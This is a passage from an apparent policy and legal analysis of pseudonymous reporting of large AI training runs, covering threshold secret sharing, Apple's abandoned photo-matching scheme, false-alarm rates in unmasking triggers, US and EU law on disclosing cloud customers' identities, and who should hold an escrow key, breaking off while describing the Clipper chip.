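In *The Edge of Privacy*, Jarecki, Lincoln and Shmatikov propose a system that opens sealed records only if they match a set pattern or a court orders it. In one of their examples, a financial regulator would see all transfers to a group of accounts once the total passed \$10,000, even if the money went through different banks. A training run split across clouds is a very similar case. But the paper is a short research proposal and doesn't show that such a system works.

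A customer could split its sealed name into shares, as a key holder can split a key, and attach the shares to the reports of its compute use. Suppose any 100 shares reveal the name and each $10^{24}$ FLOP adds one share. In the split job, the first cloud's report would contain about 62 shares, which reveal nothing about the name. The second report would bring the total to about 123, so the regulator could read the name. Unlike coins, shares would identify honest customers who passed the limit as well as cheats.

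The customer would have to prove that each share was genuine. It would also need to split its name into new shares each year, because otherwise a company that used $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP a year would lose its anonymity in the fifth year. One advantage is that the limit is built into the mathematics. A later government that wanted to unmask customers at 50 shares could change the rule for new reports but not for old ones. A key holder, by contrast, could open the old reports as soon as the law changed.

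### Apple's threshold of thirty matches

The best-documented attempt to build a trigger from accumulating shares is Apple's 2021 plan to find known images of child sexual abuse in iCloud Photos, its online photo storage:

1. The phone calculates a fingerprint of each photo before uploading it and compares the fingerprint with an encrypted list. It can't tell whether the photo matched.
2. It uploads the photo with an encrypted "safety voucher". According to Pinkas, in *Technical Assessment of CSAM Detection*, a cryptographer's review that Apple published, the voucher includes a share of a key for that user's photo information.
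3. Apple's servers can remove the voucher's outer encryption only if the photo is on the list. If an account has enough matches, the servers can assemble the key and see a low-resolution version of each matching photo.
4. A second fingerprinting program checks the matches. As Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children Technology Summary* explains, an employee then looks at the photos and, if they do show abuse, disables the account and reports it to a child-protection organisation.

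Apple (2021) expected to start with a threshold of 30 matches. The phone would add fake vouchers so that Apple couldn't tell how many matches an account had while it was below the threshold.

Apple had tested the fingerprints on 100 million ordinary photos and found three false matches. To be cautious, it assumed a much worse rate of one in a million and chose the threshold so that the chance of wrongly flagging a given account would be below one in a trillion. The arithmetic is plausible. At that assumed rate, an account with five million photos would average five false matches, and the chance of 30 or more would be about 3 in 100 trillion.

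But that calculation treats the false matches as independent. If a user took 30 nearly identical photos and one matched by mistake, the others might well match too. Compute reports could have the same problem. A provider that used the wrong peak speed for a chip would repeat the error in every report, so the regulator couldn't rely on many reports to average it out.

MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) reported that security researchers and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, feared governments could use Apple's system for mass surveillance. New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple's Concerning Privacy Changes* (2021) also found that Apple's plans had serious implications for privacy. The critics worried more about who would control the list of images than about false matches. Apple responded that it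 would include only images submitted by child-safety organisations in at least two jurisdictions. It also said it would ship the same list worldwide, let auditors check it, and refuse any government request to add other material.

Open Privacy's *A Closer Look at Fuzzy Threshold PSI (ftPSI-AD)* also criticized Apple's protocol for promising "some uncertainty" about the number of matches below the threshold without specifying how much. Educated Guesswork, a technology blog, pointed out that the second fingerprinting program had to stay secret, because otherwise an attacker could make a harmless image that fooled both programs.

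Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022, so it never tested the error rate on real accounts. The plan is also an incomplete precedent for compute in an important way, because Apple always knew whose account it was, and the threshold protected only the contents of photos. Even with such a low claimed error rate, Apple's plan still required human review before anyone was reported.

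### Events that could oblige a key holder to act

Most events that would worry a compute regulator leave no shares to assemble, so they would need a procedural trigger. A fair trigger should depend on an event that someone can observe, that the law can define precisely and that is hard to fake.

| Event | Observable? | Precise? | Hard to fake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute total passes a limit | Yes, by adding up reports under one code | Only as precise as the FLOP estimate | Mostly, if the customer signs each report |
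| Safety filing is missing | Only if the regulator can link filings to codes | Yes, once the deadline is clear | Yes, but an empty filing would pass |
| Customer matches a sanctions list | Yes, by the registrar | Yes for exact matches, less so for aliases and part-owners | Yes |
| Somebody reports an incident | Often only with the developer's name | No | No |
| Customer repeatedly splits jobs | Yes under one code, not across several | No | Fairly |

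A compute total is the easiest trigger to automate, but a large total only gives the regulator a reason to ask whether the customer has met its other duties.

A missing filing is closer to a violation, but developers file under their own names, so the regulator can't tell whether the company behind a code has filed. The office that receives safety filings could issue a signed receipt, and the customer could prove under its code that it has one. If no proof arrived by the deadline, the key holder would reveal the customer's name. The law would have to specify when the filing period starts and allow for companies that have no duty to file, which might include one that trains a model only for internal research. The receipt would show only that a document had arrived, so someone would still have to read the document.

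A sanctions match is different because the registrar can stop the job without revealing the customer's name, by declining to renew its credential. The authorities would need the name only to investigate past use. A surname or company name that resembles an entry on the sanctions list shouldn't be enough to reveal a customer's identity.

Incident reports make a poor trigger. "Incident" could mean a stolen model, a harmful answer or a power failure, and a rival could submit a false report. Developers would also have a reason not to report their own incidents if doing so revealed their identity.

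*Fair anonymity for the Tor network* (Diaz, Arroyo and Rodriguez, 2014) shows how a procedure can at least check the evidence. Tor hides its users' internet addresses by passing their traffic through several relays. The paper proposes that users add group signatures when they connect. A website could then report an abusive message, and the last relay would supply the encrypted message, its key and the user's signature. If these matched, they would tie the message to one member's connection, and the authority could open the signature or block the member.

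These checks establish who sent a message but not whether it was abusive. Diaz and colleagues leave that judgement to a policy. A compute regulator would be in the same position, because a valid signature shows that a customer ran a job but not that the job caused an incident.

A customer may repeatedly split its work across several clouds because one has too few chips or to protect itself from an outage, even though this looks suspicious. Splitting is a violation only if the customer did it to avoid a report, and no calculation can establish its motive. The regulator has little need for this trigger if all the jobs have the same code, because it can add up their compute, but the trigger wouldn't detect splitting through shell companies with separate codes.

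### Measuring the wrong amount or the wrong kind of work

Even a trigger with a precise limit depends on an estimate of compute use. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could base this estimate on hardware measurements, such as instruction counts, memory traffic and power use, instead of assuming a utilisation rate. These measurements are more accurate, but power use doesn't rise in proportion to the work done.

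Suppose the trigger is $10^{26}$ FLOP and the provider assumes 40% utilisation. A customer that used $8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP at 30% utilisation would appear to have used $1.07 \times 10^{26}$ and lose its anonymity by mistake. A customer that used $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP at 50% would appear to have used $9.6 \times 10^{25}$ and wrongly stay anonymous. As noted above, utilisation on real jobs has ranged from 21% to 56%, so these errors are realistic.

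If estimates can be off by a factor of two, the regulator could allow a margin and unmask customers automatically only above an estimated $2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. The 60,000-chip job, at $1.85 \times 10^{26}$, would then fall below the trigger. Alternatively, the regulator could define the trigger as 70 million H100-hours, which is about $10^{26}$ FLOP at 40% utilisation. That rule would be fairer to customers near the limit, but it would measure access to chips rather than training.

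Confusing training with inference (running a finished model to answer users) could cause larger errors. Heim and colleagues point out that the same chips could do one large training run, several small ones or inference. A company that used 20,000 H100s for a year to serve a popular chatbot would reach $2.5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, assuming 40% utilisation, without training anything.

A classifier might not prevent this. Heim and colleagues have doubts about the 95% accuracy measured in tests, and they expect the signs of training to change as developers adopt new methods and hardware. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by learning from scored attempts, already mixes training with inference, because the model has to produce the attempts before it can learn from them.

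Customers may also disguise their work. Kimpson's monitor detected disguised training well, but an automatic trigger must also have a very low false-alarm rate across thousands of ordinary jobs.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose providers report 10,000 jobs in a year and ten of them are violations. A test detects 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of innocent jobs. It will find nine violations and flag about 100 of the 9,990 innocent jobs. If every alarm led to an unmasking, the proportion of correct ones would be

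$$\frac{9}{9 + 99.9} \approx 8\%.$$

More than nine out of ten unmaskings would therefore expose an innocent customer. Detecting every violation would raise the share of correct unmaskings only to 9%, because the false alarms come from the much larger number of innocent jobs. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% instead would raise that share to 47%. If the test wrongly flagged 5% of innocent jobs, fewer than 2% of unmaskings would be correct.

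These figures are only an illustration, since nobody knows how many violations there would be. The number of tests matters as well. If the regulator tested only 50 very large jobs a year and one was a violation, about 65% of unmaskings would be correct on average. But with thirty customers and a daily test, there would be 10,950 tests a year. At a false-alarm rate of 1% a day, the chance that an innocent customer would stay anonymous all year is

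$$0.99^{365} \approx 2.6\%.$$

Nearly all thirty would lose their anonymity without doing anything wrong. The errors on different days probably wouldn't be independent, so the real number would be lower, but a daily check still needs a far more accurate test than an annual one.

Nobody can undo a wrong unmasking, because giving the customer a new code afterwards won't make officials forget its name.

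### Asking before unmasking

A second check would remove many false alarms if it used different evidence and its errors were independent of the first check's. In the example, a second test with the same error rates would leave eight true alarms and one false one, so 89% of unmaskings would be correct. But if both tests relied on the same wrong peak speed for a chip, the second would repeat the first one's mistake. The second check should also use evidence that an attacker can't easily tailor in advance, as with Apple's second fingerprinting program.

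The regulator could also send the customer a question through the provider, addressed to the customer's code and encrypted with the customer's public key. The customer, identified only by its code, could reply that the chips had been serving a finished model, for example, or that it had already filed the missing notification. Heim and colleagues similarly suggest follow-up checks when a provider is unsure it has classified a job correctly.

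Some of the customer's answers would need evidence. Heim and colleagues discuss confidential computing, in which a protected part of a chip can confirm facts about a job without revealing the code or data. This might let a customer prove that it hadn't been training a model, though they caution that the methods still need testing in real data centres. Until then, an auditor under a duty of secrecy could examine the job and tell the regulator only whether the answer was true.

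Suppose the questions clear 95% of the innocent customers but also a third of the violators questioned. The regulator would then unmask six of the ten violators and about five innocent customers. About 55% of the unmaskings would be correct instead of 8%, but the regulator would miss four violations instead of one. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how serious the violations are, so a late form and the theft of a dangerous model probably need different rules.

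Customers should be able to contest the decision before anyone reveals their identity. Pinkas notes that Apple's users got no direct feedback about whether their photos matched, so they couldn't have corrected a mistake at that stage. A compute customer could receive the reports and calculations behind an alarm and have, say, fourteen days to respond through a lawyer. An independent reviewer would then decide whether the event had really occurred. The deadline should start when the customer signs for the notice, because otherwise a provider could expose a customer by failing to pass the notice on.

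The regulator could suspend the job in the meantime, but that might hurt the customer more than losing its anonymity. At a dollar per chip-hour, 60,000 idle chips cost \$1.44 million a day, and many developers would rather give a regulator their name in confidence. Suspension makes more sense if continuing the job would be dangerous or illegal. Heim and colleagues mention an appeals process alongside powers to halt training.

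If customers' codes change between projects, the key holder could first link a customer's reports without naming the customer, so the regulator could check whether an alarm was part of a pattern.

A customer that is breaking the law could use the fourteen days' notice to move its model or close its accounts. This matters little for a late filing, since the provider's billing records will still exist. But if the regulator suspects sanctions evasion or theft, a warning could help the customer escape enforcement, and the regulator would do better to ask a judge to have the name released from escrow without notice.

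## Unmasking by court order or subpoena

American law gives judges no standard for deciding requests to release a customer's name from escrow, because no such escrow exists. The nearest model is the law on demanding customer records from a cloud provider. That law also governs requests that bypass the key holder and go directly to a provider that knows the customer's identity.

### Subpoenas, orders, warrants and letters

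Most of the rules are in the Stored Communications Act of 1986, now part of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* (2018). American investigators have four main ways to demand records about a cloud customer:

| Process | Who approves it | What the official must show | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative subpoena | The agency, if a statute gives it the power | That the records are relevant to an inquiry within its authority | Name, address, payment details, session times, length and type of service |
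| Court order under section 2703(d) | A judge | Specific facts giving reasonable grounds to believe that the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation | Other records about the customer, such as detailed usage logs |
| Search warrant | A judge | Probable cause, with a precise description of what to search for | Content, such as code, training data and model weights |
| National security letter | A senior FBI official | A written certification that the records are relevant to an investigation of international terrorism or spying | Subscriber and transaction records, but no content |

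A grand jury or trial subpoena covers the same customer records as an administrative subpoena. Probable cause means a fair probability that a search will produce evidence of a crime.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil-liberties group, compared the 2024 Commerce proposal with these rules and concluded that officials would need at least a subpoena for a customer's name and means of payment, and perhaps a court order for the log of internet addresses. It also listed national security letters as an option, but the section on these letters covers communication services, and a company that only rents out chips may not be one.

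Under these rules, the customer's name is among the easiest things to get, and detailed usage logs are harder. Pseudonymous reporting would reverse this, because the regulator would receive usage figures routinely but need special authority to get the name. Protecting logs more than names suits telephone and email accounts, where a log of someone's contacts usually reveals more than the subscriber's name does. The log of a training run is much less sensitive until someone attaches a name to it.

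The Bureau of Industry and Security can issue subpoenas in export investigations, so it could probably get a name from a provider whenever it suspected a breach of export law. A grand jury could do the same in a criminal case. An escrow law would have to make the key holder the only lawful source of the name for every agency. Otherwise, officials could avoid the law's conditions by getting the name from the provider. The law would also need a penalty for violations. Under the Stored Communications Act, a customer can sue over an unlawful disclosure, but a court can't exclude the evidence unless the disclosure also violated the Constitution.

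### The objection to the 2024 proposal

The Commerce Department wanted providers to routinely report foreign customers' names and training runs. In *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*, Salgado and Litt (2024) argued that the Stored Communications Act forbids this. Salgado had run Google's law-enforcement and information-security work for 13 years, and Litt had been the top lawyer in the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies.

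The Stored Communications Act bars companies that offer "computer storage or processing services" to the public from giving the government information about their customers without legal process, unless a narrow exception applies. The Commerce Department had defined the cloud companies it wanted reports from in almost the same words, so it was ordering them to do what the Act prohibits. It relied on emergency economic powers that Congress had granted in the 1970s. But a general law doesn't normally override a later, more specific one like the Act, and an executive order can't override a statute. Commerce hadn't addressed the conflict.

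The Center for Democracy & Technology agreed, and asked Commerce to drop the reports or limit them to companies outside the Act. It saw no conflict between the Act and requiring providers to collect and keep customers' names, although it disliked the idea on privacy grounds. This distinction between collecting names and reporting them supports escrow, because a provider can lawfully hold a verified name as long as it doesn't volunteer it to the government.

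Neither critique considers a report without a name, and removing the name probably would not be enough. The Act protects any "record or other information pertaining to a subscriber to or customer of" the service, and that phrase doesn't require the record to identify anyone. A report that the customer behind a certain code used $6.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in Indiana is still information about a customer, especially when the code links it to other reports. A provider could reply that Congress wanted to protect people's privacy, and that a record doesn't harm their privacy if nobody can connect it to them. That would be a good argument for a yearly total covering all customers, but a weaker one for a report from which an official could guess the customer's name.

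A provider that gives the regulator a sealed name the regulator can't read has arguably not divulged it, since to divulge something is to make it known. But if the key holder is another government agency, the government would hold both the sealed name and the key to it. The Act's ban covers every department and agency of the United States and of the individual states, and a court might not care that different offices held them. Providers could avoid this argument by keeping the sealed name and sending only the code. The key holder would then request the sealed name when it had authority to open it.

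There are several ways to make the rest of the report lawful:

- **The customer consents.** The Act allows disclosure with the customer's consent, so the provider could make consent a term of the rental. If a regulation forced every provider to demand this, however, a customer might argue that it had no real choice.
- **The customer files the report.** The Act restricts the provider and not the customer. The provider could give the customer a signed meter reading, and the customer could forward it under its own code. A provider that saw no receipt by the deadline could suspend the job without telling the government who was involved.
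- **A private body receives the reports.** The provider may disclose customer records, though not content, to anyone other than a governmental entity. But in *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), a federal appeals court treated the private centre that receives reports of child sexual abuse images as an arm of the government. A clearinghouse set up to pass compute reports to a regulator could meet the same fate.
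- **Congress changes the Act.** It already contains an exception for reports to that centre, which suggests that Congress thought mandatory reports needed one.

Only the last would clearly support a general duty to report. The second is the most interesting for pseudonymous reporting, because the group-signature designs already have the customer sign.

### When a demand for records is a search

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, and officials looking for evidence of a crime generally need a warrant. Under the third-party doctrine, however, the amendment does not protect information people voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court applied this doctrine to bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to dialled telephone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979).

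An earlier banking case, *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), is closer to compute reporting. The Court rejected the banks' challenge to a rule that made them report large cash transactions, including the customer's name, without a warrant. Two justices in the majority added that significantly extending the reporting requirements would raise difficult constitutional questions. A duty to report a few dozen very large training runs a year looks modest compared with what the Court allowed.

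The Court has since narrowed the doctrine. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that police had carried out a search when they obtained seven days of records showing which cell towers a phone had used. It reasoned that such records reveal far more than bank slips, and that people don't really choose to share them, since hardly anyone can live without a phone.

On 29 June 2026 the Court went further, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). A man had robbed a credit union in Virginia, and the police had no suspect. They obtained a geofence warrant, which asks a technology company which phones were near a place at a certain time. Google produced the data in three steps:

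1. It gave the police the locations of 19 phones that had been within 150 metres of the credit union during the hour around the robbery, without names.
2. The police picked nine of the phones, and Google gave them two hours of movements for each, inside and outside the circle, still without names.
3. The police picked three, and Google named the owners. One was Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors then charged.

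The Court held that obtaining this data was a search, even though it covered only two hours and came from a company. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) gives the vote as 6–3, with five justices joining the main reasoning.

The police procedure in *Chatrie* resembles pseudonymous reporting. Police first saw records without names, then tracked some of the people further, and asked for names last. The Court treated all three as steps in a search process and sent the case back to decide whether the warrant was valid at each step. So leaving out names doesn't seem to remove constitutional protection from records that otherwise have it.

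Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, would have held at least the second and third steps invalid, because the police chose whom to follow and whom to name without going back to a judge. They had first asked for more data on all 19 phones and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. With a stable code, a compute regulator would have even more freedom at the second step, because it could follow one customer through years of reports without asking anybody.

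A compute report is much less personal than Location History, which recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres, and could show a visit to a psychiatrist. The report shows that a company rented chips. A FLOP total looks more like a bank record, because the provider records it for its own billing and the customer has negotiated a contract and knows that the provider measures its use. The Court did, however, compare Location History with emails, documents and photographs, which people regard as their own even when they are on Google's servers. That comparison should help a customer protect its code, training data and weights, but it does little to protect the usage figures or the customer's name.

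It is unclear how much of the third-party doctrine will last. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result for different reasons, asked whether the majority meant to give it a "quiet burial". But Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, points to *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that people generally can't expect privacy in unprotected Google search records. That decision came before *Chatrie*, so it may not stand.

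The provider has rights of its own. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city rule that required hotels to show the police their guest registers on demand. A hotelier who refused could be jailed without first having a chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand. The Court said an administrative subpoena would be enough, without a warrant, if the hotel could contest it before facing a penalty. It made an exception for a few closely regulated trades, such as gun dealing and mining.

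A private registrar or key holder could probably claim the same right, so a compute law shouldn't let inspectors demand a name on the spot. But *Patel* protects the business that holds the record, not the customer. If a provider or registrar chose not to object, the customer would have no right to object under *Patel*, and the compute law would have to create one.

### How far a provider may monitor for the government

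Lu's *Compute Monitoring* (2025), a note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, is the fullest legal analysis of compute monitoring. Lu argues that the Fourth Amendment probably doesn't protect records of compute purchased, usage logs or details of the hardware assigned to a customer, because providers already record these and use them for routine business. She thinks it probably does protect encrypted content, which providers would have to break into, because a customer that encrypts its data has deliberately kept others out. She wrote before *Chatrie*, but the decision seems to leave her conclusion about business records intact and strengthen her conclusion about encrypted content.

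Because the Constitution protects usage figures only weakly, a customer probably could not rely on it to keep pseudonymous reports, or even named ones, from a regulator. Protection would have to come from statute.

Lu also asks when a provider becomes an agent of the government, which would make its monitoring subject to the Fourth Amendment. Courts have mostly let companies scan for child abuse images because the companies had business reasons to do it and no law forced them. She argues that Commerce's proposal would have passed this test because a provider would have had to report only what it already knew.

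A full pseudonymous scheme might not pass so easily. Counting chip-hours is safe because the provider already does that for its invoices. But a provider might run a classifier on every large job, to tell training from other work, only because a regulator required it. That would be a serious problem if the provider had to look at the data, but less of one if the classifier used only power and network measurements, which probably have no protection anyway.

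Courts disagree about whether the police may open a file without a warrant when a company's software has flagged it but no employee has opened it. According to Lu, two federal appeals courts have decided that opening the file goes beyond the company's own search, and two have decided that it doesn't. The same uncertainty would apply to an official who opened a customer's files because a classifier had flagged the job.

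Providers might also object under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. Lu expects courts to allow compulsory reports of plain facts, including names, payment details and the size and time of a run. A provider's opinion on whether a model could help with cyberattacks is different because it isn't purely factual. She thinks forcing a provider to write software to break its own encryption would probably be unconstitutional.

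Identity escrow is on the safer side of that line. The provider would encrypt a name it already knows, and no customer's data would become less secure. A provider that had promised its customers never to help a government identify them could still object, but the large cloud providers promise to disclose information only when the law requires it.

### What an applicant should have to show

Courts already have tests for deciding when to name somebody who has chosen to be anonymous, which they developed for lawsuits against people who post online without their names.

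In *Dendrite International v. Doe* (2001), a software company wanted the name of someone who had criticised it on a Yahoo message board. The New Jersey appeals court required the company to notify the poster, identify the exact statements, state a valid legal claim and produce evidence for each element of it. The judge would then weigh the strength of the case and the need for the name against the right to speak anonymously. The company lost because it hadn't shown that the posts had harmed it.

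The Delaware Supreme Court simplified the test in *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), where a town councillor sought a blogger's name. It kept the notice requirement and asked for enough evidence to survive a motion for summary judgment, which asks the court to decide a case without a trial. It dropped the separate balancing step, reasoning that the evidence requirement already protects the speaker. It also excused the councillor from proving the blogger's state of mind, since nobody can prove that without knowing who the blogger is.

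Compute customers couldn't claim these tests as of right. The tests protect speech, and renting chips is at best a distant relative of it. They also apply to private plaintiffs. When a federal grand jury wanted the names of anonymous reviewers on the website Glassdoor in 2017, an appeals court asked little more than whether the investigation was in good faith. But a legislature could borrow from both tests, and an applicant for the name behind a training run might then have to show:

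1. which duty the customer appears to have broken, and which reports bear on it
2. evidence for every element of the breach that the applicant can prove without the name
3. that it has put the question to the customer through the code, or that doing so would defeat the investigation
4. why it needs the name, when it could instead ask for a proof or have the provider suspend the job
5. which of the customer's other reports it wants to connect with the name, and why

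The fifth point applies only to stable codes, because naming the customer behind one report identifies the customer behind every report under the same code. The judge could forbid officials to use the other reports, although they would still know whose reports they were.

The final balancing step in *Dendrite* seems worth keeping because breaches vary so much in seriousness. Filing a form late might not justify exposing a small company's launch plans, even if the evidence of the breach was perfect.

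If the regulator applies for the name of the customer behind the split job of $1.85 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, the total alone should not be enough to pass the first step, because training a large model is legal. If the customer was also required to make a safety filing, had shown no receipt for one and hadn't answered two messages, the application should probably succeed. An official who only wants to know which company is ahead has no grounds to apply, although that may be the most tempting reason to do so.

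The amount of proof required could depend on whether the customer gets a hearing. If the customer is notified, reasonable grounds like those required for a section 2703(d) order would be enough, since the customer can respond to them. Without notice, the judge should require probable cause. An alarm from a test like the one described earlier, where only 8% of alarms are correct, would fall far short of the fair probability that probable cause requires.

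If an intelligence agency says that someone is using stolen model weights on an American cloud, it may refuse to reveal how it knows, which would prevent the judge from testing the evidence properly. A lawyer with a security clearance could argue the absent customer's side.

### Notice, secrecy and emergencies

An official who gets customer records under the Stored Communications Act doesn't have to tell the customer. The provider usually may tell the customer, unless a judge forbids it because a warning could endanger someone, lead a suspect to flee or destroy evidence, or otherwise seriously harm the investigation.

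Prosecutors obtained an order that let them decide which subpoenas in an investigation the social-media company X had to keep secret. An appeals court ruled in 2025 that the judge has to make that decision, according to *DC Circuit Strikes Down Social Media Subpoena Gag Order*. For national security letters, however, the FBI can impose secrecy by its own certification, and a judge becomes involved only if the recipient asks for a review.

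For compute, the first approach is clearly better. The judge would decide whether to keep each unmasking secret and set a date for the secrecy to end, after which the regulator would have to tell the customer what it had learned. Even late notice lets a company complain about a weak application, and it makes officials consider how a weak application would look.

Demand for names can also grow quickly once officials have a way to get them. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, then 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. If a compute regulator oversaw only thirty customers, it could unmask all of them in a year without making what looked like a large number of requests, so it should publish how many names it has requested and received.

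A provider may give officials a customer's name without legal process if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The Center for Democracy & Technology says the danger must be imminent, but Congress removed the word "immediate" from this exception in 2006. The Center is surely right that an ordinary foreign customer training a model isn't an emergency. The exception would apply if someone were using a cloud account to attack a hospital.

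The provider may refuse to disclose. Each year the Attorney General must tell Congress how many accounts the Justice Department has received such disclosures about. A key holder could similarly be allowed to reveal a customer's name immediately, but be required to explain its decision to a judge within two days. A judge who disagreed could bar the officials from using the name and have the customer informed.

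### Pseudonyms under European law

The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, applies to information about identifiable people. On 4 September 2025, the EU's highest court decided *EDPS v SRB*, which concerned whether replacing a name with a code takes information outside that law.

After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks, had to consider whether to compensate former shareholders and creditors. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025), the board issued a preliminary decision and collected their comments. It passed some of the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte, with codes in place of names. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, found that the board should have told the shareholders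 and creditors about the transfer.

The Court ruled that pseudonymised data aren't always personal data for the recipient. Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data* explains that this depends on circumstances such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person. Chiara (2025), in *Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection Law*, calls this a relative approach, since the same file can be personal data for one organisation and not for another. But the duty to inform people arises when an organisation collects their data, according to Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025). The board knew who had written the comments, so it still had that duty even though it used codes.

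In a compute scheme, the registrar and any provider that knows its customer would therefore hold personal data about the customer's directors and owners. Whether the regulator would too is less obvious. In *Breyer* (2016), the same court decided that an internet address can be personal data for a website operator that has a legal way to get the user identified. A regulator that can get a court to open a sealed list of owners seems to be in the same position. So the better the unmasking procedure works, the more likely it is that the regulator holds personal data even before it uses the procedure. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing the relative approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data, but no report of its adoption has been found.

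Personal data is information about natural persons, so the fact that Acme Ltd rented 60,000 chips is generally not personal data, whether the record uses the company's name or a code. An exception is a company whose name identifies a person, as a family firm's might.

Companies have to rely mainly on trade-secret law. A 2016 EU directive protects information that is secret and valuable because it is secret, if its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. This could cover a newcomer's rental of a large cluster, but not a well-known laboratory's use of a site listed in a public directory. The directive doesn't stop governments from requiring companies to disclose trade secrets to them, though other rules, including the AI Act's confidentiality article, limit what officials may do with the information. A company could keep its name from the regulator only if the reporting law itself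 allowed it.

### Requests from other countries

On the usual reading, the Stored Communications Act bars an American cloud provider from volunteering a customer's name to the Commerce Department but not to a foreign government, because the ban covers only American agencies. The Act also lets providers answer foreign orders made under an agreement that the Attorney General has certified to Congress. The United States has such agreements with Britain and Australia, but these agreements concern serious crime, so they wouldn't cover a foreign regulator's routine question about who was behind a training run.

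Since 2018, a provider subject to US law has had to comply with American demands for records it controls, even if it stores them abroad. If an American cloud company runs a computing job in Norway, an American court can order it to name the customer.

The EU has tried to limit this. Its Data Act requires cloud companies to take steps to prevent foreign governments from accessing non-personal data held in the EU where that would conflict with European law. Without a treaty, a company may comply with a foreign order only if the foreign legal system requires such orders to be specific and proportionate and lets a court review the company's objections, among other conditions. The company must generally tell the customer before it hands anything over. Because these rules cover non-personal data, they could protect a corporate customer's name where the GDPR doesn't. An American cloud company could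 then face a US court order that European law forbids it to obey.

An escrow system could avoid some of these conflicts by giving foreign regulators only the codes and requiring them to seek names through the customer's home country. A French regulator that wanted an American customer's name would have to apply to an American judge and meet the same standard as an American agency. This would be slow, and France might not accept that a foreign court decides whether it may learn who trained a model in a French data centre. France would have more reason to accept it if no government could unmask a customer alone.

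## Who holds the key

A French regulator might accept an escrow that no government could open alone, and an American customer might prefer one that no single agency could open. Nobody is known to have run an escrow for compute customers, so the evidence on who should hold the key comes mainly from wiretapping systems and connected cars. Any arrangement also has to be better than the simplest alternative, leaving the names with the providers.

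### Leaving the names with the provider

In this baseline, each provider keeps a plain table matching codes to customers. The regulator sees only the codes, and sends the provider a subpoena when it wants a name. American securities regulators already get investors' names from brokers in much the same way.

Keeping the table adds almost no work, because the provider needs its customers' names for invoices anyway. A thief who breaks into one provider gets only the names of that provider's customers, and there is no master key to steal. Escrow doesn't remove the table, so if providers know their customers, a key holder is one more place from which the names can leak.

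But a provider is an unreliable holder of customer identities. It has little reason to pay lawyers to fight a weak subpoena, especially if the customer is also a competitor. It may stall a well-founded one if the customer brings in \$40 million a year. It could alter the table of identities before answering, or go bankrupt and leave its files to a liquidator. And if every provider answers its own subpoenas, nobody outside the government knows how many names officials have collected in total.

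Attaching the customer's sealed name to each report would fix most of this. The provider couldn't change the name later, the record would survive a bankruptcy, and a single key holder could count how often names are unsealed. But if officials can still subpoena the provider, customers bear the added risk of a second copy of their name for very little benefit.

A legislature could also let the provider keep the table but forbid it to release a name without a judge's order and an entry in a public log. That would give customers much of the protection of escrow without any cryptography, so a more elaborate scheme would probably have to improve on it to be worth adopting.

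### The other candidates

The entries in this table are judgements, since there is no record of any of these bodies holding such a key.

| Holder | Incentives | Speed | Political pressure | Breach or insider abuse | If it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider (baseline) | Keep large customers and stay in favour with the government | Days | Through contracts and licences | Exposes one provider's customers | Files go to a buyer or liquidator |
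| Regulator | Wants the names itself | Minutes | Direct, from its minister | The same staff have the reports and the key | A successor inherits both |
| Court | No stake in who leads in AI, but little technical skill | Days or weeks | Low where judges are hard to dismiss | One theft exposes every name | Another court can take over |
| Independent agency | Protect its reputation, and its budget | Days | Through appointments and funding | One theft exposes every name | The legislature decides who gets the key |
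| Several bodies jointly | Each can refuse, and can watch the others | Days | Somebody has to press several at once | A thief needs several shares | The rest carry on, if enough remain |
| International body | Keep its members from leaving | Weeks | Members may trade favours | Many intelligence services would want the key | Members may quarrel over the key |

The regulator is the weakest candidate to hold the key, because its staff could look up a customer's name whenever they were curious. A court is a better candidate, but there is a case for separating the judge who approves revealing a name from whoever carries it out. If one office did both, no outsider would see the order before the office revealed the name.

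### The Clipper chip

The best-known attempt to share an escrow key between two public bodies is the Clipper chip, which the US government announced in April 1993. It encrypted telephone calls but let officials with authority for a wiretap decrypt them. Blaze (2011), who worked at AT&T, recounts in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the company had announced a device for encrypting calls in 1992. The government worried about losing wiretaps and persuaded AT&T to use the Clipper chip instead, promising to buy a significant number of the devices at over \$1,000 each.

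The chip worked as follows:

1. Every chip had a serial number and its own secret key, the unit key. Two federal agencies each held a share of every unit key.
2. At the start of a call, the two devices agreed on a temporary key for that call. Each chip encrypted a copy of the temporary key with its unit key.
3. The chip put this copy (80 bits), its serial number (32 bits) and a checksum (16 bits) into a 128-bit Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF. It then encrypted the whole field with a "family key" common to all the chips.
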